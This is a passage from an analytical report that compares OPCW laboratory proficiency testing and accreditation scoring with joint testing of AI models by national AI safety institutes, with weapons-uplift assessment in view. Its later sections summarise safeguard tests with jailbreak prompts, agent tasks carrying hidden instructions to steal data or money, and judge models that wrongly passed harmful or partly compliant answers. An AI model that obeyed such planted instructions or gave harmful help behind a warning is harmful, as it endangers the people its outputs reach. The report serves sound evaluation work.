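The confusion was possible because only the OPCW knew which container was the control. A laboratory's report would list what it found in each container, so someone who saw the report without the OPCW's key could mistake the control for a sample from the scene, or pretend to. The choice of chemical made this worse, because a useful control has to contain something that a designated laboratory would report. That is usually a chemical connected with weapons, and many of those are linked to some state's past weapons programme.

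Lavrov said that Spiez had found both BZ and its precursors, while the OPCW mentioned only a precursor. The laboratory's full report would settle the discrepancy, but it is confidential. The OPCW's explanation is much more credible, because control samples were an established part of its procedure and Lavrov offered no document to support his claim. Arms Control Law also disputes Lavrov's history, because the Soviet Union or Russia had a variant of BZ called Substance 78.

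Russia's foreign ministry expressed scepticism about the OPCW's investigation the next day (The Moscow Times, 2018). Russia's envoy to the OPCW, Alexander Shulgin, wanted access to the Skripals and to the British inquiry's materials, and proposed a joint investigation with Britain (Interfax, *Russia insists on access to Skripals, Russian investigators' participation*). Britain's envoy, Peter Wilson, said that the Russians were either hacking laboratories or making things up, and that either would breach the Convention's confidentiality rules (Corder, 2018, *OPCW chief rejects Russia claim of 2nd Salisbury nerve agent*).

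Lavrov had not attacked Spiez's competence, and the BZ claim depended on Spiez having done its analysis correctly. According to Tsoy's report for The Insider, Spiez wrote on Twitter that it had no doubt about the British identification of Novichok and that the strict standards for designated laboratories made their findings trustworthy. The laboratories' record in proficiency tests may have helped to keep their skill out of the argument, but it could not prevent a dispute over what the OPCW had done with their results.

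### Why the OPCW keeps laboratories anonymous

The OPCW does not share laboratories' full reports with member states, because the reports could reveal who wrote them. Designated laboratories also sign confidentiality agreements, which the OPCW says protect the integrity and independence of their work. Anonymity presumably makes it harder for a government to threaten a laboratory or lobby its staff during the analysis.

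Keeping the laboratories' names secret did not work very well in the Salisbury case. According to Arms Control Law, the Swiss foreign ministry nearly revealed Spiez's role in March by saying that it was waiting for results before deciding how to respond to Russia. After Lavrov named the laboratory, a Spiez spokesman said that it could neither confirm nor deny the claim, because it was contractually bound to the OPCW and the OPCW had refused a Russian request to identify the laboratories. Spiez was therefore not allowed to correct a false account of its own results, though no other laboratory could have done so directly.

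Publishing the reports after a case, with the names removed, would help with disputes like this one, but the instruments and methods they describe might still reveal who wrote them. A simpler remedy might be to publish the contents of the control samples after the results are in. The OPCW did something like this for Salisbury, but only after Lavrov's accusation, when the explanation could look like an excuse.

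National testers of AI models would have less anonymity to protect, because developers and other governments would usually know which institute had examined a model. The test questions could still be kept secret.

### What a second laboratory adds

The OPCW sends real samples to at least two laboratories. In an inspection procedure the OPCW describes, the inspection team divides each sample into eight portions. It gives one to the inspected state for reference, analyzes two on site, and keeps five for laboratories elsewhere. In Salisbury, two laboratories worked on each type of evidence.

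Having a second laboratory analyze the same sample can reveal a mistake in the current case, which past test grades cannot do. Suppose each laboratory wrongly reports a particular nerve agent in one sample out of 50. If their mistakes are independent, both will do so in only one sample out of 2,500. Parallel analysis therefore protects strongly against false positives caused by a dirty instrument or a careless analyst, but not against contamination that occurred before the team divided the sample.

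Using two laboratories is a weaker safeguard when a chemical is hard to find, as chemical G was in the 56th OPCW test. Based on the OPCW results, two laboratories drawn at random from the regular participants that reported on time would both have missed it 47 per cent of the time. The risk in a real case may be lower, since the OPCW uses only designated laboratories, but Germany's and South Korea's defence laboratories were among those that missed it. A control sample would not have exposed the problem unless it contained chemical G or something equally hard to find.

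Parallel analysis also makes lying harder. A laboratory that wanted to hide a nerve agent for political reasons would have to decide which unlabelled container to lie about, and a second laboratory, whose identity it might not know, could contradict it. Proficiency tests don't protect against this kind of lying, because a laboratory that would lie about a real case still has reason to answer a test honestly to get a good grade.

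Giving the inspected state a portion of the sample lets it check the result itself, but this helps only if that state doubts the finding. Under this arrangement, the reference portion in the Salisbury case would have gone to Britain, the accuser. DW reported that Russia's embassy had said in March that Moscow would not respond to Britain's accusation until it received samples of the substance.

### What a pass leaves open

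An A in an OPCW test is good evidence that a laboratory can identify chemicals like those in the test, in similar materials, and document its work. Investigations of chemical attacks usually have to answer other questions too. After Salisbury, governments also wanted to know who had made the nerve agent, and neither the OPCW nor Britain's laboratory could say where it came from. Britain's case against Russia relied on other arguments, including Russia's motive and operational experience.

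Tracing a chemical's origin takes a separate skill, chemical forensics. Analysts look for impurities and other traces that might show how a substance was made or whether two samples are related. OPCW's *Chemical Forensics* (2026), a report by its scientific advisers, says that the designated laboratories have baseline skills in this work but need to develop them. The OPCW once added an optional chemical forensics sample to its proficiency tests, but few laboratories took part. The advisers recommend trying again with a specific question and more time after the main test. Until such a test works, a laboratory's grade is little help in judging its opinion on where a chemical came from.

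The OPCW says that its proficiency tests cover chain of custody, the record of who held a sample and when, but they can cover only what a laboratory does after a package arrives. They cannot establish that a sample came from a particular door handle or that nobody tampered with it on the way. In Salisbury, the OPCW relied on its own team for this. OPCW's *Incident in Salisbury UK* (2018) says that the team worked independently of the British investigation and that no state took part in its technical work. An AI tester has the equivalent problem of making sure that the model it examined is the one the company sells.

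A good grade cannot oblige a government to accept a finding that accuses it. In the 56th test, held more than six years after the Salisbury poisoning, both Russian laboratories earned As for analysing samples prepared at Porton Down, the British laboratory that had identified the Novichok used in it.

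## How does ordinary laboratory accreditation use comparisons to support recognition across borders?

The OPCW can itself test all of the few dozen laboratories it relies on. Ordinary trade depends on more than 70,000 laboratories that test products or calibrate instruments, according to *Global ACI* from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), through which governments coordinate measurement standards. No single organisation could examine that many laboratories, so governments rely on accreditation bodies, which check the laboratories and one another.

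### The chain of trust

Suppose a laboratory in state A measures the lead in toys that a company wants to sell in state B. B's officials have never seen the laboratory. A's accreditation body has examined its staff, equipment and methods, and has accredited it for a stated scope that includes measuring lead in paint. B's officials may know little about that body either, but accreditation bodies from other countries have evaluated it.

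According to ILAC, an accreditation body must undergo this peer evaluation before it can sign the international recognition arrangement. The evaluators use a common standard for accreditation bodies, ISO/IEC 17011. Once A's body has signed, the laboratory's lead results should be acceptable in other countries without a second test.

The weak point is B's reliance on the judgement of assessors in A. If they are lenient, B may not notice until something goes wrong. Proficiency tests help because a laboratory's score depends on its answers, not on what the assessors think of its paperwork. The scores also help show whether the assessors are doing their job well. To sign the arrangement and remain a signatory, an accreditation body must show that the laboratories it accredits are technically competent, partly through comparisons with other laboratories.

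### ILAC's successor

On 1 January 2026 a new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), took over this system from ILAC and combined it with that of the International Accreditation Forum, which had done similar work for bodies that certify products and management systems. Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026) promises that existing accreditations will still be recognized and that six regional groups will continue to support peer evaluation.

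Most of their former members had moved to Global ACI by mid-April, according to its letter to regulators, *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026). ILAC still exists, mainly to protect its mark, which accredited laboratories can probably keep using until at least 2029.

ILAC's proficiency testing policy, ILAC-P9:01/2024, also has a new name. UKAS (2026), the British accreditation body, lists Global ACI-TECH-1-008 as the replacement in its June publications update and describes it as technically equivalent. The requirements below therefore still apply, although earlier documents cite the old number.

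### What accreditation bodies ask of laboratories

The policy requires accreditation bodies to make each laboratory draw up a plan for taking part in proficiency tests or other comparisons. Before granting accreditation, the body must check that the plan represents the laboratory's whole scope.

A laboratory accredited for hundreds of measurements cannot take a test for each one, so it groups them into areas of technical competence. A good result for one measurement counts as evidence for the others in its area. Two measurements usually belong in different areas if they need different training, equipment or experience. A laboratory could probably group its measurements of lead and cadmium in drinking water if it uses the same instrument for both, but not its measurements of lead and bacteria. The laboratory's testing plan also sets how often it is tested in each area, based on risk factors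 such as staff turnover, the difficulty of the method and how others will use the results. ILAC names forensic science, food safety and medicine as fields that need a high level of assurance.

After a poor result, the accreditation body has to look for evidence that the laboratory corrected the problem promptly. It also needs a procedure for laboratories that repeatedly do badly. The policy itself sets no number of failures after which a laboratory loses its accreditation. A draft policy UKAS (2026) put out for consultation would let an applicant with an unsatisfactory result gain accreditation if it has dealt with the cause. The OPCW's rules for designation are much stricter.

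The rules for laboratories with no suitable proficiency test matter most for AI. ILAC counts a test as available only if a competent organiser already offers it and can deliver results reasonably soon. A test may be suitable even if it covers only an important part of the laboratory's work. If no suitable test is available, the laboratory must justify another way of checking its results, and the accreditation body must verify that it works. As alternatives, UKAS mentions reference materials, which have known properties, and repeated measurements.

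By this definition, no proficiency test is available to AI testers. An accreditation body could therefore accredit an AI tester without any interlaboratory comparison, provided it was satisfied with the alternative. A state that wanted foreign AI testers to have passed a proficiency test would have to require that in addition to accreditation.

Even where good tests exist, they are only part of the evidence. UKAS also expects laboratories to consider internal quality control, comparisons between independent techniques, and blind samples that a laboratory gives its own staff. A laboratory that does a lot of this can justify taking fewer external tests. External comparisons are still useful because they can reveal a laboratory-wide bias that internal repeats would reproduce, such as one from a badly calibrated instrument.

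### What the other state accepts

The signatories to the arrangement are accreditation bodies, and a regulator normally recognizes their accreditations by citing the arrangement in its own rules. Global ACI's letter includes a model clause that requires results and certificates to come from a body that a signatory has accredited "for the relevant standard and scope". A report on cadmium from a laboratory accredited only for lead in paint would not satisfy the clause.

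A government can accept a foreign laboratory's result without accepting the decision that the other government bases on it. Suppose the laboratory in A finds 95 milligrams of lead per kilogram of paint. A allows up to 100 and lets the company sell the toy, but B allows only 90. B can accept the figure of 95 without repeating the measurement and still ban the toy.

Weapons-uplift findings are harder to divide in this way. "The model answered 40 of 50 questions correctly" is a test result, and B could accept it as it accepts the figure for lead. "The model gives no significant uplift" also depends on what A's tester considers significant, so accepting it means accepting A's threshold along with A's measurement.

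### How organisers score a number

The OPCW asks laboratories to identify what is in a sample, but most laboratories have to measure how much of a substance is present. ISO 13528 (ISO, 2022), the international standard on statistics for proficiency testing, explains how to score such results. Each of the four main scores is the laboratory's result minus the assigned value, divided by some measure of how large an error is reasonable.

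In the formulas below, x is the laboratory's result and X is the assigned value. The standard deviation for proficiency assessment, σ, is the spread expected among laboratories that all met the requirements. The standard uncertainties u(x) and u(X) are standard deviations that describe the doubt about x and X. The expanded uncertainties U(x) and U(X) are here twice the standard ones, so each figure plus or minus its expanded uncertainty gives a range with about 95 per cent confidence.

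The example in the last column uses an assigned value of 50 with a standard uncertainty of 0.5, and a σ of 2.5. The laboratory reports 56 with a standard uncertainty of 2. Eurachem's leaflet for laboratories, *Understanding PT performance assessment*, sets out the cut-offs, which apply to the size of the score regardless of its sign.

| Score | Formula | Acceptable | Warning | Unacceptable | Example |
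|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | (x − X) / σ | 2 or less | between 2 and 3 | 3 or more | 2.4, warning |
| z′ | (x − X) / √(σ² + u(X)²) | 2 or less | between 2 and 3 | 3 or more | 2.35, warning |
| zeta (ζ) | (x − X) / √(u(x)² + u(X)²) | 2 or less | between 2 and 3 | 3 or more | 2.9, warning |
| Eₙ | (x − X) / √(U(x)² + U(X)²) | less than 1 | none | 1 or more | 1.46, failure |

The difference is 6 in every row. For z, the divisor is 2.5, which gives 2.4. For zeta, the divisor is the square root of 4 + 0.25, or about 2.06, which gives 2.9. For Eₙ, the expanded uncertainties are 4 and 1, so the divisor is the square root of 17, or about 4.12, which gives 1.46.

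The z score shows whether the result is close enough by the organiser's standard. The z′ score also allows for uncertainty in the assigned value, u(X). Eurachem recommends z′ when u(X) is more than 0.3 times σ. In the example, that limit is 0.75 and u(X) is 0.5, so the organiser can use z.

Zeta and Eₙ measure whether the laboratory was as accurate as it claimed to be. If the laboratory had reported 56 with a standard uncertainty of 4 instead of 2, its zeta would drop to 1.5, which is acceptable, while its z would stay at 2.4. A laboratory can therefore pass on zeta by claiming a large uncertainty. It can also score poorly on zeta with a nearly correct result if it claims too small an uncertainty. A result of 51.5 with a claimed uncertainty of 0.5 has a z of only 0.6 but a zeta of 2.1. An organiser who cares about both accuracy and honest uncertainty should look at z and zeta together.

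Zeta and Eₙ give different verdicts only because their cut-offs differ. When the expanded uncertainties are twice the standard ones, Eₙ is half of zeta, so an Eₙ of 1 corresponds to a zeta of 2. A result just above that point gets a warning under zeta but fails under Eₙ. A government that wanted to rely on "laboratories that passed" would need to know which score the organiser had used.

Some organisers set the largest error they will allow, often as a percentage, as in the blood lead study. ISO 13528 lets the organiser set σ at one third of this allowance, which links it to z. In the example σ is 2.5, so the allowance is 7.5, or 15 per cent of the assigned value, and the laboratory's error of 12 per cent is within it.

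A single score cannot show why a laboratory was wrong. A reading of 56 might come from an instrument that always reads high or from random error on one day. The standard's basic model does not separate the two, because that requires results from several rounds or several test items.

### Where the assigned value comes from

All of these scores depend on the assigned value, and ISO 13528 gives five ways to set it. An organiser who made the test item can calculate the value from what went into it, which the standard calls formulation. The organiser can also use a certified reference material, whose certificate states its value and uncertainty, or have one laboratory measure the item. The other two methods use a consensus of results, either from several expert laboratories or from the participants themselves.

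A participant consensus is convenient because the organiser does not need to know the right answer, but it can be wrong if many laboratories make the same mistake. In the earlier lead example, the median of the five results was 13.0, although the true figure was 10. If the organiser had used that median as the assigned value, with the same allowance of 1.5 micrograms, the four wrong laboratories would have passed and the accurate one would have failed.

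A consensus value also makes sense only if competent laboratories' results cluster around one value. If half the participants use one method and get 40, and the other half use another and get 60, the average of 50 matches neither group's results.

ISO 13528 allows organisers to use participants' results to set the assigned value and the criteria for judging errors, but says it is generally better to set both independently of those results. Organisers can base σ on expert judgement, earlier rounds, a general statistical model, an earlier study of the method's precision, or the spread of results in the current round. Using the current spread is risky when everyone does badly. If the assigned value is 50 and five laboratories report 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60, the standard deviation of their results is 7.9, so the laboratory that reported 60 gets a z of 1.3 and passes. With σ fixed in advance at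 2.5, it would get a z of 4 and fail.

An independent value can be wrong too, if the organiser's own laboratory makes a mistake. *PL-1 Proficiency Testing* (2024), the policy of the American accreditation body PJLA, requires organisers to take part in comparisons themselves if they set values with an in-house laboratory or an unaccredited subcontractor.

The standard does not limit these ideas to chemistry. A test item may be a data set, and an organiser may grade expert opinions if it can compare them objectively with an independent reference value or a consensus. For AI testers, finding a credible assigned value is therefore a much bigger obstacle than the arithmetic.

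### Comparisons between national measurement institutes

An ordinary laboratory can trace the accuracy of its instruments through a series of calibrations to a national metrology institute, which maintains a country's measurement standards. The national institutes have no better laboratory to turn to. Germany's institute has no authority over Japan's, and neither has a known correct value to check its results against.

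The institutes recognize one another's measurement standards and calibration certificates under an arrangement drawn up in 1999 by the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), which supervises the BIPM. Much of the technical evidence comes from key comparisons, in which institutes measure the same item or similar ones and each reports a value with its uncertainty. The participants then agree on a key comparison reference value, often an average that gives more weight to the more precise results.

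Each institute's degree of equivalence has two parts, its deviation from the reference value and the expanded uncertainty of that deviation:

d = x − X_ref, with U(d) = 2u(d)

Here x is the institute's result, X_ref is the reference value, and u(d) is the standard uncertainty of the difference between them. If the absolute value of d is no larger than U(d), the result is consistent with the reference value. The degree of equivalence between two institutes is the difference between their results, x₁ − x₂, with an expanded uncertainty of 2√(u₁² + u₂²) if their errors are independent.

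In an invented example, three institutes measure lead in water from a polluted river. The true amount is unknown because the lead was not added in a measured quantity, so the average of the results serves as the reference value. Institute A reports 100.2 micrograms per litre, B reports 100.0 and C reports 100.7, each with a standard uncertainty of 0.1. The average is 100.3, and the deviations from it are −0.1, −0.3 and +0.4. Because each result is also part of the average, U(d) is 0.16. Only A's deviation is within that limit, so only A is consistent with the reference value.

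If the institutes leave C out, B is no longer inconsistent. The average of A and B is 100.1, and each deviates from it by 0.1, which is within the U(d) of 0.14. C is now 0.6 from the average, with an expanded uncertainty of 0.24. This could mean that C is wrong, or that C is right and A and B made the same mistake. To find out which, the institutes would have to look for a physical cause, such as a contaminated container or a flaw in one method.

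According to UKAS's draft, comparisons between national institutes have a different purpose from proficiency tests in the strict sense, although good results in them can count as evidence of competence where necessary. The distinction is useful for AI because national testers that all examine the same commercial model are in a similar position to the institutes, since nobody built the model to give a known amount of weapons uplift. However, the testers lack the institutes' agreed units and long experience of estimating uncertainties.

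### When only a few laboratories take part

Some fields have too few laboratories for a normal proficiency test. In these fields, ILAC's policy puts more weight on a laboratory's other checks. It also lets laboratories organise small comparisons among themselves. If they want to use the results as evidence that their work is valid, they should follow the relevant parts of ISO/IEC 17043 and EA-4/21, a European guide on judging whether a small comparison is good enough. UKAS's draft refers laboratories to the same guide.

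Small comparisons organized in this way carry less formal weight. The international arrangement recognizes a proficiency test organizer as competent only if a signatory has accredited the organizer for that work. Otherwise, the accreditation body must make sure the laboratory has evidence of the organizer's competence. A group of national AI testers that set up its own comparison would start in this weaker position.

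Having few participants also causes statistical problems, especially if the organiser calculates the assigned value from their results. The standard uncertainty of an average is the spread of the results divided by the square root of their number. If the results spread as widely as σ, it takes 12 participants to bring this uncertainty below Eurachem's limit of 0.3σ, and the Network has only ten members. The organiser could use z′ instead of z, but z′ allows only for uncertainty the organiser has estimated.

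Taking σ from the same few results is worse. NIST's *ISO 13528 ZSCORE* explains that an ordinary z score uses the average and standard deviation of the data, whereas the ISO version uses an assigned value and a σ that the organiser chooses. If the organiser of a small test chooses the participants' own average and standard deviation, one very bad result shifts the average towards itself and increases the standard deviation. The highest possible score among n participants is then (n − 1)/√n, however wrong the result. This maximum is 1.79 with five participants, which is too low for even a warning, and 2.85 with ten, which is too low for a fail.

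Statistical methods that limit the influence of extreme results reduce this problem, but they cannot identify which laboratory in a small group is right. The organiser can avoid the problem by setting the assigned value and σ independently of the participants' results, so that even a sole participant can fail.

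## What have governments learned from testing the same AI models together?

The Network has published three joint tests of AI models. None concerned weapons, but they are the best public evidence of how closely official testers agree when they examine the same model. Three members prepared the first test for the Network's opening meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, and the other two followed in February and July 2025. There is no sign of a fourth, and Adan and colleagues counted only three in November 2026.

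### Three institutes and one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes the exercise as a proof of concept. The institutes wanted to learn how to test a model jointly, so they accepted benchmarks (standard sets of questions) that were probably too easy to reveal much about the model.

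All three institutes used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. Only the American institute ran a third benchmark, in fourteen languages, so its results can't be compared between institutes. The F1 score in the table gives partial credit for partly correct answers.

| Institute | GSM8K, per cent correct | SQuAD2.0, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
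| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On GSM8K, each institute showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same examples. Their first results still differed by 6.5 percentage points. The institutes then shared their code and read the model's replies together. They found they had set different limits on reply length and used different software to extract the final answer. A model that solves a problem can be marked wrong if its reply is cut short or the software misses the answer.

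Singapore's corrected score was within 0.2 points of the American one. The remaining gap between the British and American scores, 1.6 points, is about as large as chance could explain. Ordinary debugging removed most of the disagreement, which is encouraging. But the institutes found the problem by comparing results, and a tester working alone might never have looked for it, since 89.9 per cent is a believable score.

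The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD2.0. The American institute told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time tuning detailed instructions for this benchmark. The British and Singaporean institutes gave basic instructions, and Singapore added four examples. The model scored 9.4 points higher in the American test than in the British one.

The margins in the table are too small to cover a gap of that size because they allow for chance but not for the choice of prompt. If they are standard uncertainties, as their size suggests, the difference between the British and American scores has an expanded uncertainty of only 1 point. A foreign government that saw only the British result would have had no reason to suspect that the same model could score 82.7. Averaging the three results would not help much, because the average is 77.8 and the model can score higher,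 as it did in the American test.

### Safeguards in ten languages

Every current member except the United States took part in the second exercise, which tested whether models' safeguards work in languages other than English. Singapore led it, together with Japan and the UK according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) explains that the institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with up to 699 prompts per language. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules.

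Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan and Australia independently repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings on slightly different computer set-ups. These repeats were the closest the exercise came to checking reproducibility, but the main findings don't include a figure for how well the repeated results matched Singapore's.

Most institutes translated prompts and judged the models' answers. A third language model, used as a judge, first labelled each answer acceptable or unacceptable, and the institutes' annotators then labelled the same answers. The judge model's labels differed from the annotators' on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu, 10.6 per cent in Mandarin, 8.9 per cent in Farsi, 8.3 per cent in French and 6.7 per cent in Korean. In the other four languages, including English, the figure was 5 per cent or less.

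The judge and human annotators disagreed most often over answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. In one case, a user who had a lock of hair from a named man asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and recommended talking to a lawyer. The judge accepted this answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the human annotator thought it encouraged the user. The same weakness would be dangerous in weapons testing, where a model might warn a user about nerve agents and then explain how to make one.

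Vij and colleagues let the human label decide whenever the two disagreed. That rule is reasonable, but it does not make the human labels an assigned value. Most languages had few annotators, and some annotators changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. The right label could also depend on national law. Canada's institute judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian rules. T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a prompt meant to test copyright violations no longer did. States that all ban weapons uplift should differ less, though they might still disagree about where general chemistry ends and help with a weapon begins.

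### Agents, fraud and leaked data

The same nine members ran the third exercise, which the Network published in July 2025. It tested AI agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a web browser to do tasks. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) focused more on method than on results because agent testing was so new. They do not name the models, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests on them.

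Singapore led the first of two strands, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The strand tested two agents, Model A (a larger closed model) and Model B (a smaller open one), on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but either contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money or were easy to carry out unsafely. An agent passed if it behaved safely, but refusing a harmless task counted as a failure. Model A passed 33 to 57 per cent of the tasks and Model B 14 to 35 per cent, depending on the language.

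Two other models, C and D, judged the agents' work, and human annotators checked it. Model C disagreed with the humans in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and Model D in 23 to 41 per cent. The averages were about 23 and 28 per cent, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans. For example, they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Some also passed agents that had begun a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, which the humans counted as partial compliance.

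These rates are higher than in the second exercise, partly because an agent's long series of actions is harder to judge than a single answer. After feedback from that exercise, the institutes also kept the judges' verdicts off the human annotators' main worksheet to avoid influencing them, so the earlier figures may have understated the disagreement.

Several institutes published their own figures for the languages they annotated. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each judge disagreed with the humans.

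| Language and institute | Fraud, Model C | Fraud, Model D | Leaks, Model C | Leaks, Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (Australia) | 12 | 16 | 20 | 34 |
| French (France) | 10 | 14 | 20 | 34 |
| Korean (South Korea) | 9 | 16 | 25 | 28 |
| Hindi (Singapore) | 27 | 44 | 25 | 52 |
| Kiswahili (Kenya) | 30 | 38 | 45 | 45 |
| Mandarin (Australia) | 34 | 45 | 52 | 65 |

Some of these figures do not fit the overall ranges. Model D's overall disagreement rate for Mandarin must be between 45 and 65 per cent, but the highest rate for any language in the main results is 41 per cent. The rates probably differ because the institutes treated unclear cases differently. The main results leave out cases that the humans marked "not applicable", whereas Australia partly attributes its high rates to such cases.

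Several institutes reported on the same English runs, which also allows a rough comparison of how their staff scored the results. Canada, South Korea and France reported similar overall pass rates for Model A (57.1, 59.5 and 60 per cent). The institutes agreed less on 25 harmless tasks that an agent could mishandle. Japan reported that Model B passed seven of them (28 per cent), while Australia reported three (12 per cent). Many of the failures were technical, so the two institutes may have disagreed about how to score an agent whose tools broke down.

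A high pass rate did not always mean that an agent was safe. Model B resisted hidden malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English. Canada's institute suspected that the model was worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected the models to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A finding of no weapons uplift could also result from this kind of weakness, in which case it might not hold for the next version of the model.

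France's institute proposed "uplift metrics", such as the share of malicious tasks that an agent completes. These measure what the agent does rather than what a person gains from using it, so a high score would be at most a warning sign of weapons uplift.

### Hacking tasks and broken test environments

The UK led the second strand, on cybersecurity. Its institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia all ran the tests. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) confirms the EU's participation. They used two open models, E and F, and two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking tasks of professional difficulty, and InterCode has 79 that proved much easier. In each task the agent has to find a hidden string of text, called a flag. Software can check the flag, so the tests needed no judge.

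The three institutes began with the same baseline settings to make sure their set-ups matched. Each agent had ten attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. Each institute then varied different settings. Seah and colleagues do not give separate scores for each institute, and their statistical model has no term for which institute ran a test. The exercise therefore shows how settings affect a score, but not how closely the British, European and Australian testers would agree.

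The choice of benchmark affected scores most. Model E solved about two thirds of its attempts on InterCode but only about a tenth on Cybench. More elaborate prompts did not help, and the overall statistical analysis found no significant effect of prompts. On InterCode, Model E averaged 67.5 per cent with the ordinary prompt, 62.0 per cent with added instructions on reasoning, and 62.8 per cent with those instructions and a worked example. Model F averaged 56.5, 55.6 and 50.8 per cent with the same three prompts. In the first exercise, though, the institute with the most carefully tuned prompt got the highest SQuAD2.0 score. More instructions do not guarantee better elicitation, so a tester has to try several prompts and see which works.

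Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's replies are, affected the two models differently. On InterCode, Model E's average score fell by about 39 per cent as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while Model F's barely changed. But the key findings at the end of the cybersecurity strand swap the two models' results, and UK AISI repeats the mistake in its summary.

Doubling Model E's limit of 2.5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, because the model was mostly repeating itself. It had used up the original limit in about 81 per cent of its failed attempts on Cybench. Removing one of the agents' main software tools lowered scores slightly, but the agents usually worked around the loss.

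Repeated attempts were more informative. Model E solved 39 of the 79 InterCode tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model F was similarly inconsistent on 45. A tester that allowed only one attempt per task could easily conclude that a model can't do something it can do half the time. The uncertainty in the scores shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off. The main results of the second exercise and of the fraud strand, however, come from single runs.

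Faults in the test environment were another problem. The agents worked inside virtual machines, simulated computers that keep them away from real systems. A keyword search found signs of faults in 40 per cent of Model F's failed attempts on InterCode and 13 per cent of Model E's. In one task, the agent could not download a file that an ordinary web browser could reach, and both models failed all ten attempts. In another, the instructions misnamed a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

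The agents might have failed some of these tasks anyway, and Seah and colleagues think that more capable models would have worked around many of the faults. But a fault like this makes a model look less capable than it is, just as weak elicitation does. The wrong file name was in the benchmark's own instructions, so every institute that used them unchanged would have had the same problem. Their agreement would have been misleading, as it was for the four laboratories in the invented lead example.

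### Why these were not proficiency tests

The Network did not aim to grade its members. It set no pass mark, and no institute would have lost anything by doing poorly. Singapore corrected its first GSM8K score, and the Network published both the original and the corrected score. In an OPCW proficiency test, the evaluators would have ignored the correction and graded the original report.

Some tasks in the exercises had known answers, but these were only for grading the models. GSM8K comes with the correct solution to each problem, and each hacking task has its flag. Organisers could not work out from these what overall score a competent tester should report for a particular model. Nobody knew in advance that Llama-3.1 405B should get about 96 per cent on GSM8K, so the organisers had no assigned value to mark Singapore's 89.9 per cent against. In the fraud strand, the institutes had to rely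 on human judgement even to decide whether an agent had passed.

The institutes also worked together so closely that their agreement is weak evidence of each one's own ability. In the first exercise, their experts met every week and fixed one another's code. In the next two exercises, Singapore ran most of the language tests and wrote the instructions for the annotators. This is a sensible way to develop a method, but laboratories that collude fail under the OPCW's biomedical scheme.

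Outside these exercises, the British and American institutes also jointly tested two commercial models in late 2024, before their release: Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The tests covered biology and cybersecurity, which are closer to weapons uplift than school maths is. But a joint test can measure agreement only where both institutes independently give the model the same tasks. Where each uses its own tasks, the second institute's results add evidence about the model but very little about the first institute's accuracy.

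### The July 2026 guidance

After the third exercise, the Network turned from joint testing to written guidance. The American institute, CAISI, hosted a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where members reached a preliminary consensus on automated evaluation. NIST (2026) says this consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, including its draft guidance on benchmarks. The Network's guidance builds on that draft and was ready for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It is meant for third-party evaluators who use existing tests, many of whom are new to the work.

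The guidance standardises procedure more than results. NAAIMES asks evaluators to define what they want to measure before they start and to justify their choice of benchmark. It also asks them to begin with small trial runs, attempt each question several times and report the uncertainty of the score. Their records should include the model's replies, the judge's verdicts, the exact version of the model and the company that hosted it, because the same model can have noticeably different abilities when hosted by different companies. An organiser who wanted every tester to examine the same model would have to check for such differences, much as the OPCW checks that its samples are uniform.

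On comparability, NAAIMES separates the scoring of answers from the way a tester obtains them. Evaluators should always use the same criteria and graders when they compare models. But to measure what a model can do, they may adapt the prompts and settings to bring out its best performance. This is sound advice for measuring capability, but two testers can both follow the guidance and still report different scores.

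NAAIMES also says evaluators who use a judge model should check a representative sample of its verdicts against human verdicts, and suggests using more than one judge. It sets no limit on disagreement, so a judge that differed from the humans in 28 per cent of cases, as Model D did on average, would not automatically be ruled out. A proficiency test would need to limit this disagreement, or at least the errors in the final result.

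The guidance would probably have caught the problem with Singapore's first GSM8K score, because it recommends reading the transcripts of failed runs. It would not have removed the difference in SQuAD2.0 scores, where each institute chose a different prompt and recorded its choice. NAAIMES also recommends checking that early results are broadly consistent with the developer's scores or other published ones, and investigating large differences. This is a good way to find a broken set-up, but it could make agreement between testers less informative. If several testers look for mistakes only when their scores differ from the developer's, their results may agree with the developer's for that reason alone.

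The guidance doesn't cover human uplift studies, tests of safeguards or evaluations of agents, although safeguards and agents were the subjects of the second and third exercises. AISI says members plan to focus particularly on agents in their next guidance. The current guidance also doesn't explain how to interpret results, so two testers who followed every step and got the same score could still disagree about whether it amounts to weapons uplift.

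## Which parts of a weapons-uplift assessment can another country's laboratory repeat?

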